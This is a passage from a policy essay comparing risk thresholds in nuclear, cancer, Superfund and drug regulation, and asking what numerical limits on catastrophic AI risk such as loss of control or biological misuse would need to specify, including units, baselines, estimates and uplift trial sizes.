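The best defence of de minimis rules is practical. The legal scholar Matthew Adler argues in *Why De Minimis?* (2007) that fully rational policymakers would have no use for them. Real policymakers have limited attention, so some cut-offs may be justified as shortcuts, although Adler thinks it is unclear which ones. ONR uses its lower limits this way. Its inspectors generally stop seeking improvements once a risk falls below the relevant limit, but the operator must still make reasonable improvements by law. The shortcut is harder to defend for extinction risks, because few other demands on a regulator's attention could matter more.

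Defenders of a cut-off also have to choose where to put it. Martin Peterson discusses three options in *What Is a De Minimis Risk?* (2002): a fixed number, the smallest risk that science can detect, and the level that occurs in nature. Detectability is a poor guide to extinction risk, since a species could easily survive for fifty years with a 1% risk every year and notice nothing. Russell's limit is based on the natural level, but that level depends on whether we use a best estimate or an upper bound. Our species has survived for at least 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on the yearly risk of natural extinction at about 1 in 67,000, which is 1,500 times Russell's figure. Even this bound is questionable, because people could only observe a history in which they survived.

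### Absolute and marginal risk

So far, these limits have applied to *absolute risk*, the whole risk from a system or activity. AI companies increasingly assess *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use many baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

Suppose the chance of a major biological attack is 1% a year without AI, and a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the current risk. The first model raises the risk to 1.1%, which becomes the baseline for the second. After 20 such releases the risk is 3% a year, even though every developer has followed the rule. Ziosi and colleagues report Alaga and Chen's warning that shifting baselines could have this "boiling frog" effect, with absolute risk rising across the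 industry without anyone noticing.

The total can also be high when every company's marginal risk is zero. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, and any one model is enough to raise the yearly risk from 1% to 3%. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another, so each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing. But if all five withdrew, the risk would fall by two percentage points.

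Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. A company that withdraws its model in this example deprives its customers of the benefits without making anyone safer. A government that can restrain all five companies should instead compare the risk with what it would be if none of them sold such a model. A fixed baseline, such as the world before any company released a model with the dangerous ability, would stop the limit from drifting upwards, but a single company could not use it to decide what to do when its competitors have already exceeded the limit.

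Other industries also use comparisons. Ziosi and colleagues mention a European transport principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Because this allows no increase in risk, a long series of approvals cannot make new systems gradually more dangerous. The US nuclear goals use other accidents and other causes of cancer as the baseline, so a reactor cannot qualify merely because other reactors are equally dangerous.

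### Numerical limits proposed for AI

Few people have proposed numerical limits for AI catastrophes. The figures use different units, so the table shows how much risk each would allow over a century in which companies make ten releases a year. The figure from Koessler and colleagues is an example of a risk a company might accept, not a recommended limit.

| Source and harm | Limit | Unit | Risk allowed over a century |
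|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, loss of control | 1 in 100 million | Per year | 1 in a million |
| Wasil and colleagues, biological weapons or loss of control (each) | 1 in 100,000 | Not stated | 0.001% if per century, 0.1% if per year, 1% if per release |
| Wasil and colleagues, extreme concentration of power | 1 in 1,000 | Not stated | 0.1% if per century, 10% if per year, 63% if per release |
| Koessler and colleagues, a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon | 0.01% increase | Per release | Up to about 10%, if the increase is in percentage points |

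The proposal by Wasil and colleagues omits a unit, and the choice of unit changes the permitted risk by a factor of several hundred or more. A "0.01% increase" is also ambiguous. If the existing risk is 1%, an increase of 0.01 percentage points adds 1 in 10,000, while a relative increase of 0.01% adds 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by suggesting a threshold template that limits how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood of a specified amount of harm.

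A more precise unit would still leave open who should set the threshold. Behrens and Özcan compared the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries and found that governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, weighing it against the benefits, while companies must show that they meet the standard. AI companies mostly do both themselves. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with safety margins to allow for uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice, but encourage companies to experiment with thresholds in the meantime.

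The nuclear comparison is also limited for AI misuse, because Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, does not use its numerical framework for security decisions. Intelligent attackers plan and adapt, unlike failing pumps, so ONR relies on qualitative judgements about the threat, the vulnerability of possible targets and the harm an attack could do. A numerical limit on accidental loss of control at least resembles the limits on reactor accidents. A limit on the chance that terrorists use AI to build a weapon would require a kind of estimate that ONR does not attempt for attacks on the sites it regulates.

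## Cancer risk regulation: how the choice of estimate changes the decision

The best-known limit in risk regulation is a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime. It is about seventy times stricter than the British limit of one in a million per year, although the two sound alike. Even a limit with a clear unit does little to determine which risks are acceptable until the regulator also specifies how to calculate the risk. US agencies have changed both the limit and the calculation, and their records show how much each affects decisions.

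### From zero to one in a million

In 1958, the US Congress added the Delaney Clause to federal food law. It forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose and whatever the benefits. Similar clauses cover colourings and drugs for farm animals. These clauses amount to an exclusion test with a threshold of zero, and no experiment could show that a carcinogen meets it.

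The clause for animal drugs has an exception that lets farmers give cattle a carcinogenic drug if an FDA-approved test finds no residue of it in the meat. Cooper (1985), in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, explains that this was hard to apply because every chemical test has a limit below which it detects nothing, so "no residue" only means none that the test could find. Merrill (1978), in *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*, notes that the smallest detectable amount fell from 50 parts per million in 1958 to parts per trillion twenty years later. The same steak could therefore have passed in 1958 and failed in 1978, and drug companies had reason to prefer less sensitive tests.

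The FDA had to decide how much risk was too small to matter before it could decide how sensitive a test had to be. It borrowed a number from Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute. After inspectors found traces of a carcinogenic herbicide in cranberries in 1959, the government asked the institute how to identify safe doses of such chemicals. Mantel and Bryan published a method in 1961. They needed a definition of "safe" to illustrate it, and chose a 1 in 100 million chance of cancer. According to *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991), Mantel said "We just pulled it out of a hat" when asked how they had picked the figure.

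The FDA gave its reasons in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* quotes the main passages. In 1973, the FDA proposed a limit of 1 in 100 million, which it called "arbitrary but conservative". In 1977, it raised the limit to 1 in a million. In 1979, it explained that the limit should not significantly increase cancer, but should otherwise be as high as possible so that farmers could use the drugs. Outsiders had suggested limits from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA found it "difficult to choose" between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and chose the stricter one. After another revision in 1985, it issued the present rule in 1987.

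The FDA used upper bounds on risk, which have a reputation for strictness, to relax a zero-risk law. In 1980, it approved lead acetate, a colouring in Grecian Formula hair dye, although lead causes cancer in animals that eat it. Each application added about half a microgram of lead to the blood, which already contained at least 35 micrograms, and the FDA estimated that the cancer risk was well below 1 in a million. Two years later, it announced that it could estimate "an upper limit of risk" reliably enough to approve additives with carcinogenic impurities. According to Cooper, who had been the agency's chief counsel, the FDA extended this reasoning in 1985 to colourings that were themselves carcinogenic. A federal appeals court rejected that extension in 1987, ruling that the Delaney Clause for colourings makes no exception for trivial risks.

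By then, other agencies were using one in a million for purposes unrelated to cattle. In 1991, Kelly asked officials at the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FDA and many other organisations where the number came from, and none could document it. One guessed it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another had assumed that it "sounded like such a nice phrase".

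Kelly concludes that the one-in-a-million figure was arbitrary and that the public had hardly discussed it, since the FDA received only two comments. But the FDA's 1979 text refers to many comments that the original limit was too strict. The figure had a documented basis, which most of its later users had never read, but that basis was a policy compromise. Kelly's stronger criticism is that the figure's purpose changed. The FDA meant it as a risk small enough to ignore, while others treated it as the most they should accept. Kelly compares this to deciding that a car is practically stationary at one mile an hour and then making that the motorway speed limit.

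After a 1987 court decision, the EPA adopted a range of acceptable cancer risks as its general policy for air pollution, according to the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person, but as many people as possible should face no more than 1 in a million. In 1990, the EPA adopted the same range for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, with 1 in a million as a "point of departure" rather than a fixed goal. In practice, regulators have often accepted higher risks. Kelly cites a study of 132 federal decisions that put the usual limit at about 1 in 10,000. The FDA accepted that level for industrial chemicals called PCBs in fish because the chemicals were widespread and fish is nutritious. Workplace regulators have generally not required risks below 1 in 1,000, a level the Supreme Court called significant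 in its 1980 Benzene decision.

### The calculation behind the limit

Nobody can observe a one-in-a-million risk in a laboratory. By the rule of three, ruling it out directly at 95% confidence would take 3 million rats without a tumour. Toxicologists instead give high doses to a few hundred animals and extrapolate to the low doses that people receive. The estimated risk depends heavily on the shape of the dose-response curve they use.

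Mantel and Bryan assumed that the risk follows a bell curve and that each tenfold cut in the dose moves it one standard deviation further into the tail, so the risk falls faster and faster as the dose shrinks. The FDA later replaced this curve with a straight line, so that a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk. The table shows what each combination of curve and limit would permit, starting from a dose that causes cancer in 10% of animals.

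| FDA text | Limit | Curve | Permitted dose, as a share of the 10% dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1 in 100 million | Mantel-Bryan | about 1/21,000 |
| 1977 | 1 in a million | Mantel-Bryan | about 1/3,000 |
| 1979 | 1 in a million | Straight line | 1/100,000 |

Raising the limit a hundredfold increased the permitted dose only about sevenfold. Switching to a straight line then cut the dose by a factor of 34. In this example, the FDA's rule therefore became almost five times stricter between 1973 and 1979, even though its limit was loosened.

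The EPA also uses a straight line unless there is enough evidence for another shape. Its analysts fit a curve to the animal results and find the *point of departure*, a dose within or near the tested range that causes a modest increase in tumours, often 10%. They usually take the lower 95% confidence limit on that dose to avoid understating the chemical's potency, since a more potent chemical causes the same harm at a lower dose. The slope of a straight line from there to zero is the chemical's *slope factor*, an upper bound on the cancer risk per unit of dose.

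The analysts then estimate how much of the chemical a person takes in. For waste sites, they consider someone with unusually high exposure. Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, describe the calculation for polluted groundwater. The analysts use an upper confidence limit on the average concentration, or the highest concentration detected if that is lower. They assume a person drinks two litres of the water a day (about the 90th percentile) for 30 years (about the 95th). The averages are 1.4 litres and nine years.

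Suppose a chemical causes tumours in an extra 10% of rats at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, according to the best-fitting curve. The lower confidence limit on that dose is 0.5 milligrams. The slope factor is 0.1/0.5, or 20 percentage points of risk per milligram, compared with 10 points on the best-fitting curve. For a 70-kilogram adult who drinks the water 350 days a year, with exposure averaged over a 70-year life, the two sets of inputs give the following risks.

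| Input | Cautious value | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Added cancer risk per daily mg/kg | 20 points | 10 points |
| Concentration in the water | 50 µg per litre | 30 µg per litre |
| Water drunk per day | 2 litres | 1.4 litres |
| Years of exposure | 30 | 9 |
| **Lifetime cancer risk** | **1.2 in 10,000** | **7 in a million** |

With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the water fails on the cautious inputs and passes easily on the central ones. No input differs by more than a factor of about three, but the final risks differ by a factor of 16.

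Some of these cautious inputs allow for uncertainty, and others reflect a choice about whom to protect. The upper bound on potency allows for chance variation in the rat study, and a larger study could lower it. The 30 years of exposure describe people who do stay that long, and more research would not shorten their exposure. An official could reject upper bounds and still use 30 years to protect long-term residents. That would be a best-estimate test for a highly exposed person, not an exclusion test.

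The 95% limit on the slope factor covers only the sampling error in the animal study, not the possibility that people are more sensitive than rats or that the true curve has a different shape. If a chemical causes tumours in rats but is harmless to people, this cautious figure is far too high, and if people are much more sensitive than rats, it may be too low.

### Multiplying cautious assumptions

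When an analyst multiplies several upper bounds, the result is usually more cautious than any of them. Suppose that a risk is the product of three independent inputs, each with a lognormal distribution of the same width σ. The 95th percentile of each lies 1.645σ above its median on a logarithmic scale, so the product of the three 95th percentiles lies 3 × 1.645σ above the overall median. But independent errors partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only √3 × σ. The number of standard deviations above the median is therefore:

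(3 × 1.645σ) / (√3 × σ) = 1.645 × √3 ≈ 2.85

This is about the 99.8th percentile, even though the analyst chose 95% confidence for each input. Probably nobody decided that the percentile should be so high. With five such inputs, the result would be at about the 99.99th percentile.

If each of the three inputs has a 95th percentile five times its median, multiplying those 95th percentiles gives a risk estimate 125 times the median risk. The true 95th percentile of the risk is only 16 times the median, and the mean is about four times the median. A regulator who used the multiplied estimate would overstate the 95th percentile by a factor of nearly eight and the mean by a factor of about 30.

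This compounding depends on the inputs being independent and similarly uncertain. If they all rise and fall together, the product of the three 95th percentiles is exactly the 95th percentile of the risk. If one input is ten times as uncertain as each of the others on the logarithmic scale, the product is at about the 97.5th percentile, because that input accounts for most of the uncertainty in the result. Critics who only count cautious assumptions can therefore exaggerate the problem.

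To check how much compounding happened in practice, Viscusi and Hamilton simulated the range of possible risks at 86 waste sites by drawing concentrations and exposures at random. At nearly two-thirds of the sites, the risk calculated under EPA guidelines was in the 99th percentile of the results. This shows that the agency was protecting against much rarer combinations than its individual inputs suggest. It does not mean that the EPA was 99% confident about anyone's risk, because the simulation combined differences between people with uncertainty about the sites.

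The usual remedy, which Winkler and colleagues recommend, is to choose a percentile only at the end of the calculation. An agency can still choose 99.8% confidence, but it has to state that choice.

### What mean values did to the waste sites

Superfund is the federal programme for cleaning up America's worst hazardous waste sites. Under a 1991 EPA memo, a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000 generally requires a cleanup. Between that level and 1 in a million, the site manager may order one but has to justify it. Below 1 in a million, cancer risk is generally not a reason for the EPA to clean up a site.

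Viscusi and Hamilton studied 150 sites where the EPA made decisions in 1991 and 1992. For 67 of them, they could recalculate the highest risk from swallowing soil or water, using mean values for the concentration, the amount swallowed and the years of exposure.

| Result under the 1991 memo | EPA's cautious inputs | Mean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup required | 94% of sites | 54% |
| Site manager decides | 5% | 43% |
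| Cleanup generally not pursued | 1% | 3% |

About 27 of the 67 sites dropped out of the top category, although the chemicals in the ground and the threshold stayed the same. The sites' average risk fell by a factor of 20, from 3.8% to 0.19%. *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) found a similar pattern across 141 sites, where the EPA's estimates were 27 times those based on mean values. Both analyses kept the EPA's upper bounds on potency, so replacing those too would probably have moved more sites out of the top category.

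A little over half of the 67 sites would have required a cleanup under either estimate. The choice of estimate matters most when a risk is within about a factor of 20 of the threshold, as it was at many of these sites. Using mean values and lowering the threshold by a factor of 20 would not reproduce the EPA's decisions, because the gap between the two estimates varies from site to site.

The cleanups looked like poor value even on the cautious figures, with a median cost of $384 million per cancer case avoided when economists valued a life at about $5 million. The median rose to $6.4 billion with mean concentrations, a ten-year delay before cancers appear and a 3% discount rate. The delay and discounting explain part of this 17-fold increase, but most of it probably comes from the lower concentrations, because a 3% rate takes only about two-thirds off the value of preventing a cancer even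 40 years from now.

However, most of the waste came from ignoring how many people were at risk. The EPA judged each site by the risk to one highly exposed individual, who could be a hypothetical future resident. Of the 731 cancers that the cleanups would prevent over 30 years, 652 were at a single site in Sunnyvale, California. The median site accounted for 0.017 cases. If the EPA had carried out only the larger projects that cost less than $5 million per case, it would have spent $72 million instead of $2.2 billion and still prevented 704 of the 731 cancers. This calculation uses the EPA's cautious exposure values, so a regulator can count the people exposed and compare benefits with costs while still using upper bounds.

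Protecting the hypothetical residents was also expensive. Once Viscusi and Hamilton limited cleanups to sites with risks of at least 1 in 10,000, ignoring people who might one day move onto a site saved a further $420 million and left three more cancers unprevented. They quote Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, on a swampy New Hampshire dump where no children played. It was already clean enough for children to eat some of its soil 70 days a year, and making it clean enough for 245 days would have cost $9.3 million.

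In *The Superfund Debate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Katherine Probst objects that Viscusi and Hamilton compare the full cost of cleanups with cancer cases alone. At old mines, which are among the most expensive sites, the main danger is often nervous system damage from lead. Her criticism of the cost per cancer case is fair, but it is less damaging to their main conclusion, because they also counted people exposed to doses harmful in other ways. Cleaning up only the sites that cost less than $100 million per cancer case would still have protected about 100,000 of the 113,000 people in that group. Viscusi and Hamilton acknowledge that the data on other illnesses and environmental damage are thin.

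Politics would still have influenced these decisions under a different estimate. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton studied 130 cleanups and found that the target risks depended largely on political factors and on biases in how people perceive risk. With mean values, site managers would have had discretion over 43% of the 67 sites, giving politics and bias more opportunity to affect the decisions.

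### The dispute over central estimates

The White House budget office, which reviews major federal rules, has for decades pressed agencies to use central estimates. In 1990, it objected to cautious assumptions on much the same grounds as Nichols and Zeckhauser. In 1995, Congress considered bills that would have required agencies to report central estimates, but did not pass them. Viscusi and Hamilton designed their reanalysis to show what such changes would do. Opponents saw the bills as an attempt to weaken regulation, and argued that gaps in toxicology could also make risk estimates too low.

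Adam Finkel, a risk analyst who later directed health standards at the US workplace safety agency, developed that last argument. He replied to the budget office's supporters that they counted only the assumptions that overstate risk, though other standard assumptions understate it. Assessing one chemical at a time misses any extra harm from combinations, and treating untested chemicals as harmless misses any harm they cause. Whether the final figure is too high depends on the balance between these errors, so listing only the errors on one side can't settle the question.

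People also differ in how easily they get cancer, because of their genes, age and health. A 1994 National Academies report, to which Finkel contributed, criticised the EPA for leaving these differences out of its standard calculation and recommended that it assume some variation. Suppose that 10% of people are ten times as susceptible as everyone else, and that a chemical gives a typical person a 1 in a million risk. The susceptible group's risk is then 10 in a million, and the average risk is 1.9 in a million. "Central estimate" could mean the typical person's risk or the average, neither of which shows how much danger the susceptible group faces. If the limit is 1.5 in a million, the chemical passes when the regulator uses the typical person's risk and fails when it uses the average.

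In 2006, the budget office proposed common standards for risk assessments across the government, including central estimates. A National Academies committee called the draft "fundamentally flawed" and recommended withdrawing it. Finkel and the National Academies show that the EPA's figures are not reliable worst cases, but not that they are too low overall. An upper bound on potency may happen to cover the most susceptible people, but nobody can say by how much.

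The dispute reopened in 2026, when the EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, told its offices to review past decisions that relied on the agency's main database of chemical hazards. In *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, Fotouhi (2026) argues that combining cautious assumptions can produce "safe" levels far below natural levels. His main example is ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. He says the choice of curve and the use of an upper confidence limit made the official safe level up to five times too strict.

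A factor of five is small by the standards of cancer risk assessment, but it can change a decision. An estimated risk of 3 in 10,000 for a community near a sterilisation plant would be above the EPA's usual upper limit. Dividing that estimate by five would give 6 in 100,000, which is within the acceptable range.

Fotouhi also cites the criticism that the safe level is at least 10,000 times lower than the amount of ethylene oxide naturally in the human body. This doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. If the safe level corresponds to a one-in-a-million risk and risk is proportional to dose, the natural amount would cause cancer in about 1 person in 100. That may be too high, but it is not impossible, since about one American in three gets cancer.

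Critics question the motives behind the memo as well as its reasoning. ProPublica reported that Fotouhi had worked as a lawyer for Medline, a company that uses ethylene oxide. Maria Doa of the Environmental Defense Fund, who worked on chemical regulation at the EPA for more than 20 years, said the agency was adopting industry's talking points. The EPA replied that Fotouhi had met all ethics obligations and that any change to a rule would still require public participation. The memo moves hazard assessments from a separate scientific programme to the offices that write the rules. If those offices choose both the threshold and the estimate, they can loosen a rule by changing the estimate, which attracts much less attention than changing the threshold.

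Communities may also lose access to published risk estimates, and without them outsiders can't apply either test. In August 2026, Mulkey reported in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that the agency's latest air pollution data left out the cancer risk figures that residents had used for decades to hold polluters to account.

### What an AI threshold would have to specify

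The FDA's rule for animal drugs shows how much detail a usable threshold needs. *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1987) defines the risk as a maximum lifetime chance of cancer in the test animals. The FDA calculates the dose that corresponds to a risk of 1 in a million, uses the lowest result if there are several studies, and converts it into a concentration in meat. The drug company must then supply a test that can detect that concentration. A finding of "no residue" counts as a pass only with such a test, so a company gains nothing by using a crude one.

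Most AI thresholds proposed so far give a number but don't specify which estimate to compare with it. In the earlier lognormal example, where the upper bound was a hundred times the median, using the median instead of the upper bound would have the same effect as raising the threshold a hundredfold, which is as large as the change the FDA made openly in 1977.

Koessler and colleagues would similarly derive capability thresholds from a risk threshold. A regulator who copied the FDA would also require tests sensitive enough to detect a capability at its threshold. The hard part is converting capability to risk. Toxicologists can extrapolate from tumour counts at high doses, and they still disagree about the shape of the dose-response curve. Nobody has comparable data on how attacks increase as AI models become more helpful to attackers.

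Compounding also affects AI risk models. In the earlier example of a four-step attack, setting every step at its 95th percentile would overstate the upper bound fourfold if the errors were independent. An AI rule should therefore specify the confidence level for the final risk and require developers to justify any assumption that errors are independent.

In regulating cancer risk, the EPA has to decide whether to protect the average resident or the one who drinks the most water. That choice largely disappears when a catastrophe would kill everyone, because everyone is equally exposed. The gap between a best estimate and an upper bound then comes entirely from ignorance, and research could in principle reduce it.

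## Drug trials and AI uplift trials: how much evidence it takes to exclude a harm

Drug regulators write exclusion tests into their guidance. They name the harm, the limit, the confidence level and what a company must do if its drug fails, so anyone can calculate how large a trial has to be. The same calculation applies to AI *uplift trials*, in which some participants attempt a task with an AI model and others attempt it without one. The *uplift* is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it.

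### The heart-rhythm rule

The QT interval, measured on an electrocardiogram, is roughly the time the heart's main pumping chambers take to contract and recover. A drug that lengthens it can set off an abnormal rhythm called torsade de pointes, which can lead to sudden death. Several drugs have been withdrawn from the market for this reason.

These deaths are too rare to count in an ordinary trial, so regulators limit a drug's effect on the QT interval instead. The FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), which American, European and Japanese regulators adopted together, calls for a dedicated study, usually in healthy volunteers. A drug passes if the 95% upper bound on its average effect is below 10 milliseconds at the time of day when the effect is largest.

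Drugs that lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause torsade. The regulators set the limit at 10 milliseconds because a study that excludes an effect of that size gives reasonable assurance that the true effect is no more than about 5. The limit therefore allows for some uncertainty, and a drug with a true effect of 7 milliseconds could pass if the study were very precise.

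These studies can be small because every volunteer provides a measurement. Suppose the measured changes vary between people with a standard deviation of 8 milliseconds. To have a 90% chance of passing a drug with no effect, a study needs 11 people on the drug and 11 on a placebo. If the drug adds 5 milliseconds, the study needs 44 people in each group, because halving the distance to the limit quadruples the number required. Real studies need somewhat more people because the drug has to pass at every measurement time.

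A badly run study could miss a dangerous drug. The guidance therefore recommends a *positive control*, usually a drug that reliably lengthens the interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the study cannot detect that drug's effect, a clean result for the new drug is little evidence of its safety.

A drug that fails the test can still reach patients, but the company has to monitor heart rhythms more closely in later trials, and the label may carry restrictions. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, 46 of the drugs in 205 applications to the FDA lengthened the QT interval, and the agency approved 41 of them with restrictions. The magazine credits the rule with preventing unexpected deaths from torsade, but says that companies have also dropped many new molecules because they suspected a rhythm problem, even though failing the test would not have ruled out approval.

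### Heart attacks and diabetes drugs

The FDA approves diabetes drugs because they lower blood sugar. In 2007, an analysis of 42 trials suggested that one of them, rosiglitazone, increased the risk of a heart attack by 43%. Cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death in people with diabetes, so a drug could control their blood sugar and still shorten their lives.

The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) responded by requiring an exclusion test for every new type 2 diabetes drug, even those with no sign of harm. The test used the *risk ratio*, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the drug divided by the rate without it. Before approval, the company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could start selling the drug but generally had to run another trial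 to show that it was below 1.3.

The required size of such a trial depends on the number of cardiovascular events, not directly on the number of patients. Suppose that half the patients take the drug and the trial continues until D patients have had an event. If the drug is harmless, about D/2 of the events occur in each group. The standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is then:

√(2/D + 2/D) = 2/√D

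The upper end of the interval is 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. The estimate also varies by chance, and for a harmless drug it will be more than 1.28 standard errors too high one time in ten. To give a harmless drug a 90% chance of passing, the trial needs enough room below the limit, M, for both:

(1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√D = ln M

D = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)² ≈ 42 / (ln M)²

This gives 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. Lisa Yanoff of the FDA presented the same figures to an advisory panel in *History of the 2008 Cardiovascular Guidance* (2018), along with the number of patient-years needed if 3% of patients have an event each year.

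| Risk ratio to exclude | Events needed | Highest best estimate that passes | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 4,067 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 8,533 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 20,367 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 1.04 | 154,233 |

If following one patient for a year cost $10,000, excluding a risk ratio of 1.8 would cost about $40 million, excluding 1.3 about $200 million and excluding 1.1 about $1.5 billion. No trial of a realistic size can exclude every increase in risk, so a regulator who asks for an exclusion test has to decide how large an increase the trial may leave unexcluded. At a 3% annual event rate, a risk ratio of 1.3 means nine extra events a year for every 1,000 patients.

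The numbers also assume that the drug has no effect on the risk. To have the same chance of excluding 1.3, a company would need about 1,500 events if the drug raised the risk by 10%, and about 310 if it lowered the risk by 10%. The upper end of a 95% interval has a 2.5% error rate on that side, which makes it stricter than the 95% upper bound in the heart-rhythm rule. With a 95% upper bound, 498 events would be enough to exclude 1.3.

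The FDA checked the best estimate as well as the upper bound because an exclusion test with a generous limit can accept a risk that the evidence has confirmed. Its guidance warned that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound were below 1.8. In that case the interval would run from about 1.25 to 1.8, so the trial would have shown that the drug was harmful, but the drug would still have passed the upper-bound test.

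### What the diabetes trials found

Before 2008, makers of diabetes drugs had very little evidence about heart attacks. The FDA (2018) counted 40 cardiovascular events in the original trials of saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. Even if 18 events split evenly between two equal groups, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk would reach 2.5.

Trials with few events can also make a drug look better than it is. In saxagliptin's early trials, 0.7% of patients on the drug had an event, compared with 1.3% of the others, suggesting that it halved the risk. A later trial with 1,222 events found no difference in risk (a ratio of 1.00). The two results are not strictly comparable, because the early trials enrolled healthier patients and recorded events less carefully. But anyone who trusted the early estimate would have credited the drug with a benefit it did not have.

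By 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the new rule, with about 72,000 patients between them.

| Drug | Patients | Events | Best estimate | Upper end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1,222 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Alogliptin | 5,380 | 621 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| Lixisenatide | 6,068 | 805 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 772 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Liraglutide | 9,340 | 1,302 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
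| Semaglutide | 3,297 | 254 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Canagliflozin | 10,142 | 1,011 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Exenatide | 14,752 | 1,744 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

All eight drugs passed. The semaglutide trial was designed to exclude 1.8 before approval, with 122 events, but it also met the stricter limit because the drug turned out to be protective. All eight would also have passed a best-estimate test with a limit of 1.3, so the choice of test didn't change any verdict. But people learned more from having to exclude a harm, because companies would have had little reason to run such large trials if a favourable estimate from 40 events had been enough.

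The most useful findings were ones the rule did not require. Four of the drugs reduced cardiovascular events. In the empagliflozin trial, 3.7% of patients on the drug died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo. The FDA later approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing cardiovascular deaths, as RAPS reported in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for New Type 2 Diabetes*.

The trials also revealed other harms. Saxagliptin increased hospital admissions for heart failure by 27%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 51%. It would have failed if the FDA had applied a limit of 1.3, meaning a 30% increase, to heart failure. Canagliflozin nearly doubled the rate of amputations, as Granger and Sharma (2020) note in *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies*. Passing an exclusion test shows that a drug is safe only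 with respect to the harm the test measures.

Critics said the trials had become too expensive and discouraged new drugs, according to Evidence-Based Diabetes Management's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018). Nobody seems to have published a reliable average cost. Granger and Sharma mention $2 billion, but that figure covers a drug's whole development, from discovery to approval. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist whose work on rosiglitazone had led to the rule, replied that doctors had learned things from the trials that they would not otherwise have known, and that weaker standards were unlikely to make the drugs cheaper.

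### Why the FDA dropped the rule

In October 2018, an advisory panel voted 10 to 9 that every new diabetes drug should still need evidence excluding cardiovascular harm. Most members wanted to replace the two stages, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Many favoured a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. A limit of 1.5 would have required about 256 events, roughly twice as many as the first stage but less than half as many as the second.

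In its draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the FDA withdrew the rule because none of the trials had found an increase in heart attacks and strokes and some had found a decrease. The FDA now asks for at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, with minimum numbers of older patients and of patients with heart or kidney disease. A company may still have to exclude a particular risk if the earlier trials show signs of a problem.

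The new requirement specifies the amount of testing but not the size of the risk increase that the tests must rule out. If a comparison group of the same size had an event rate of 1% a year, the trials would produce about 80 events, enough to exclude slightly more than a doubling of the risk. At an event rate of 3%, they would produce about 240, enough to exclude an increase of about 50%. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement but rule out quite different increases in risk.

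The evidence from the eight drugs would not pass a strict exclusion test. If none of eight independent drugs is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful drugs is 31%. The drugs also came from only three classes, and most of the panel acknowledged that nobody knew how they affected the heart. The FDA in effect used its best estimate, that another harmful drug was unlikely, and weighed it against the cost of testing every drug. This was a reasonable way to decide when to stop requiring exclusion, but it relied on evidence produced by the exclusion test.

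### A rare complication in 68,000 infants

Ruling out a rare harm takes a much larger trial. In 1999, the maker of the first American vaccine against rotavirus, a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, withdrew it because it sometimes caused intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. The risk was roughly 1 in 10,000. Merck then tested its own vaccine, RotaTeq, in about 68,000 infants, half of whom received a placebo. Timo Vesikari and colleagues reported the results in 2006.

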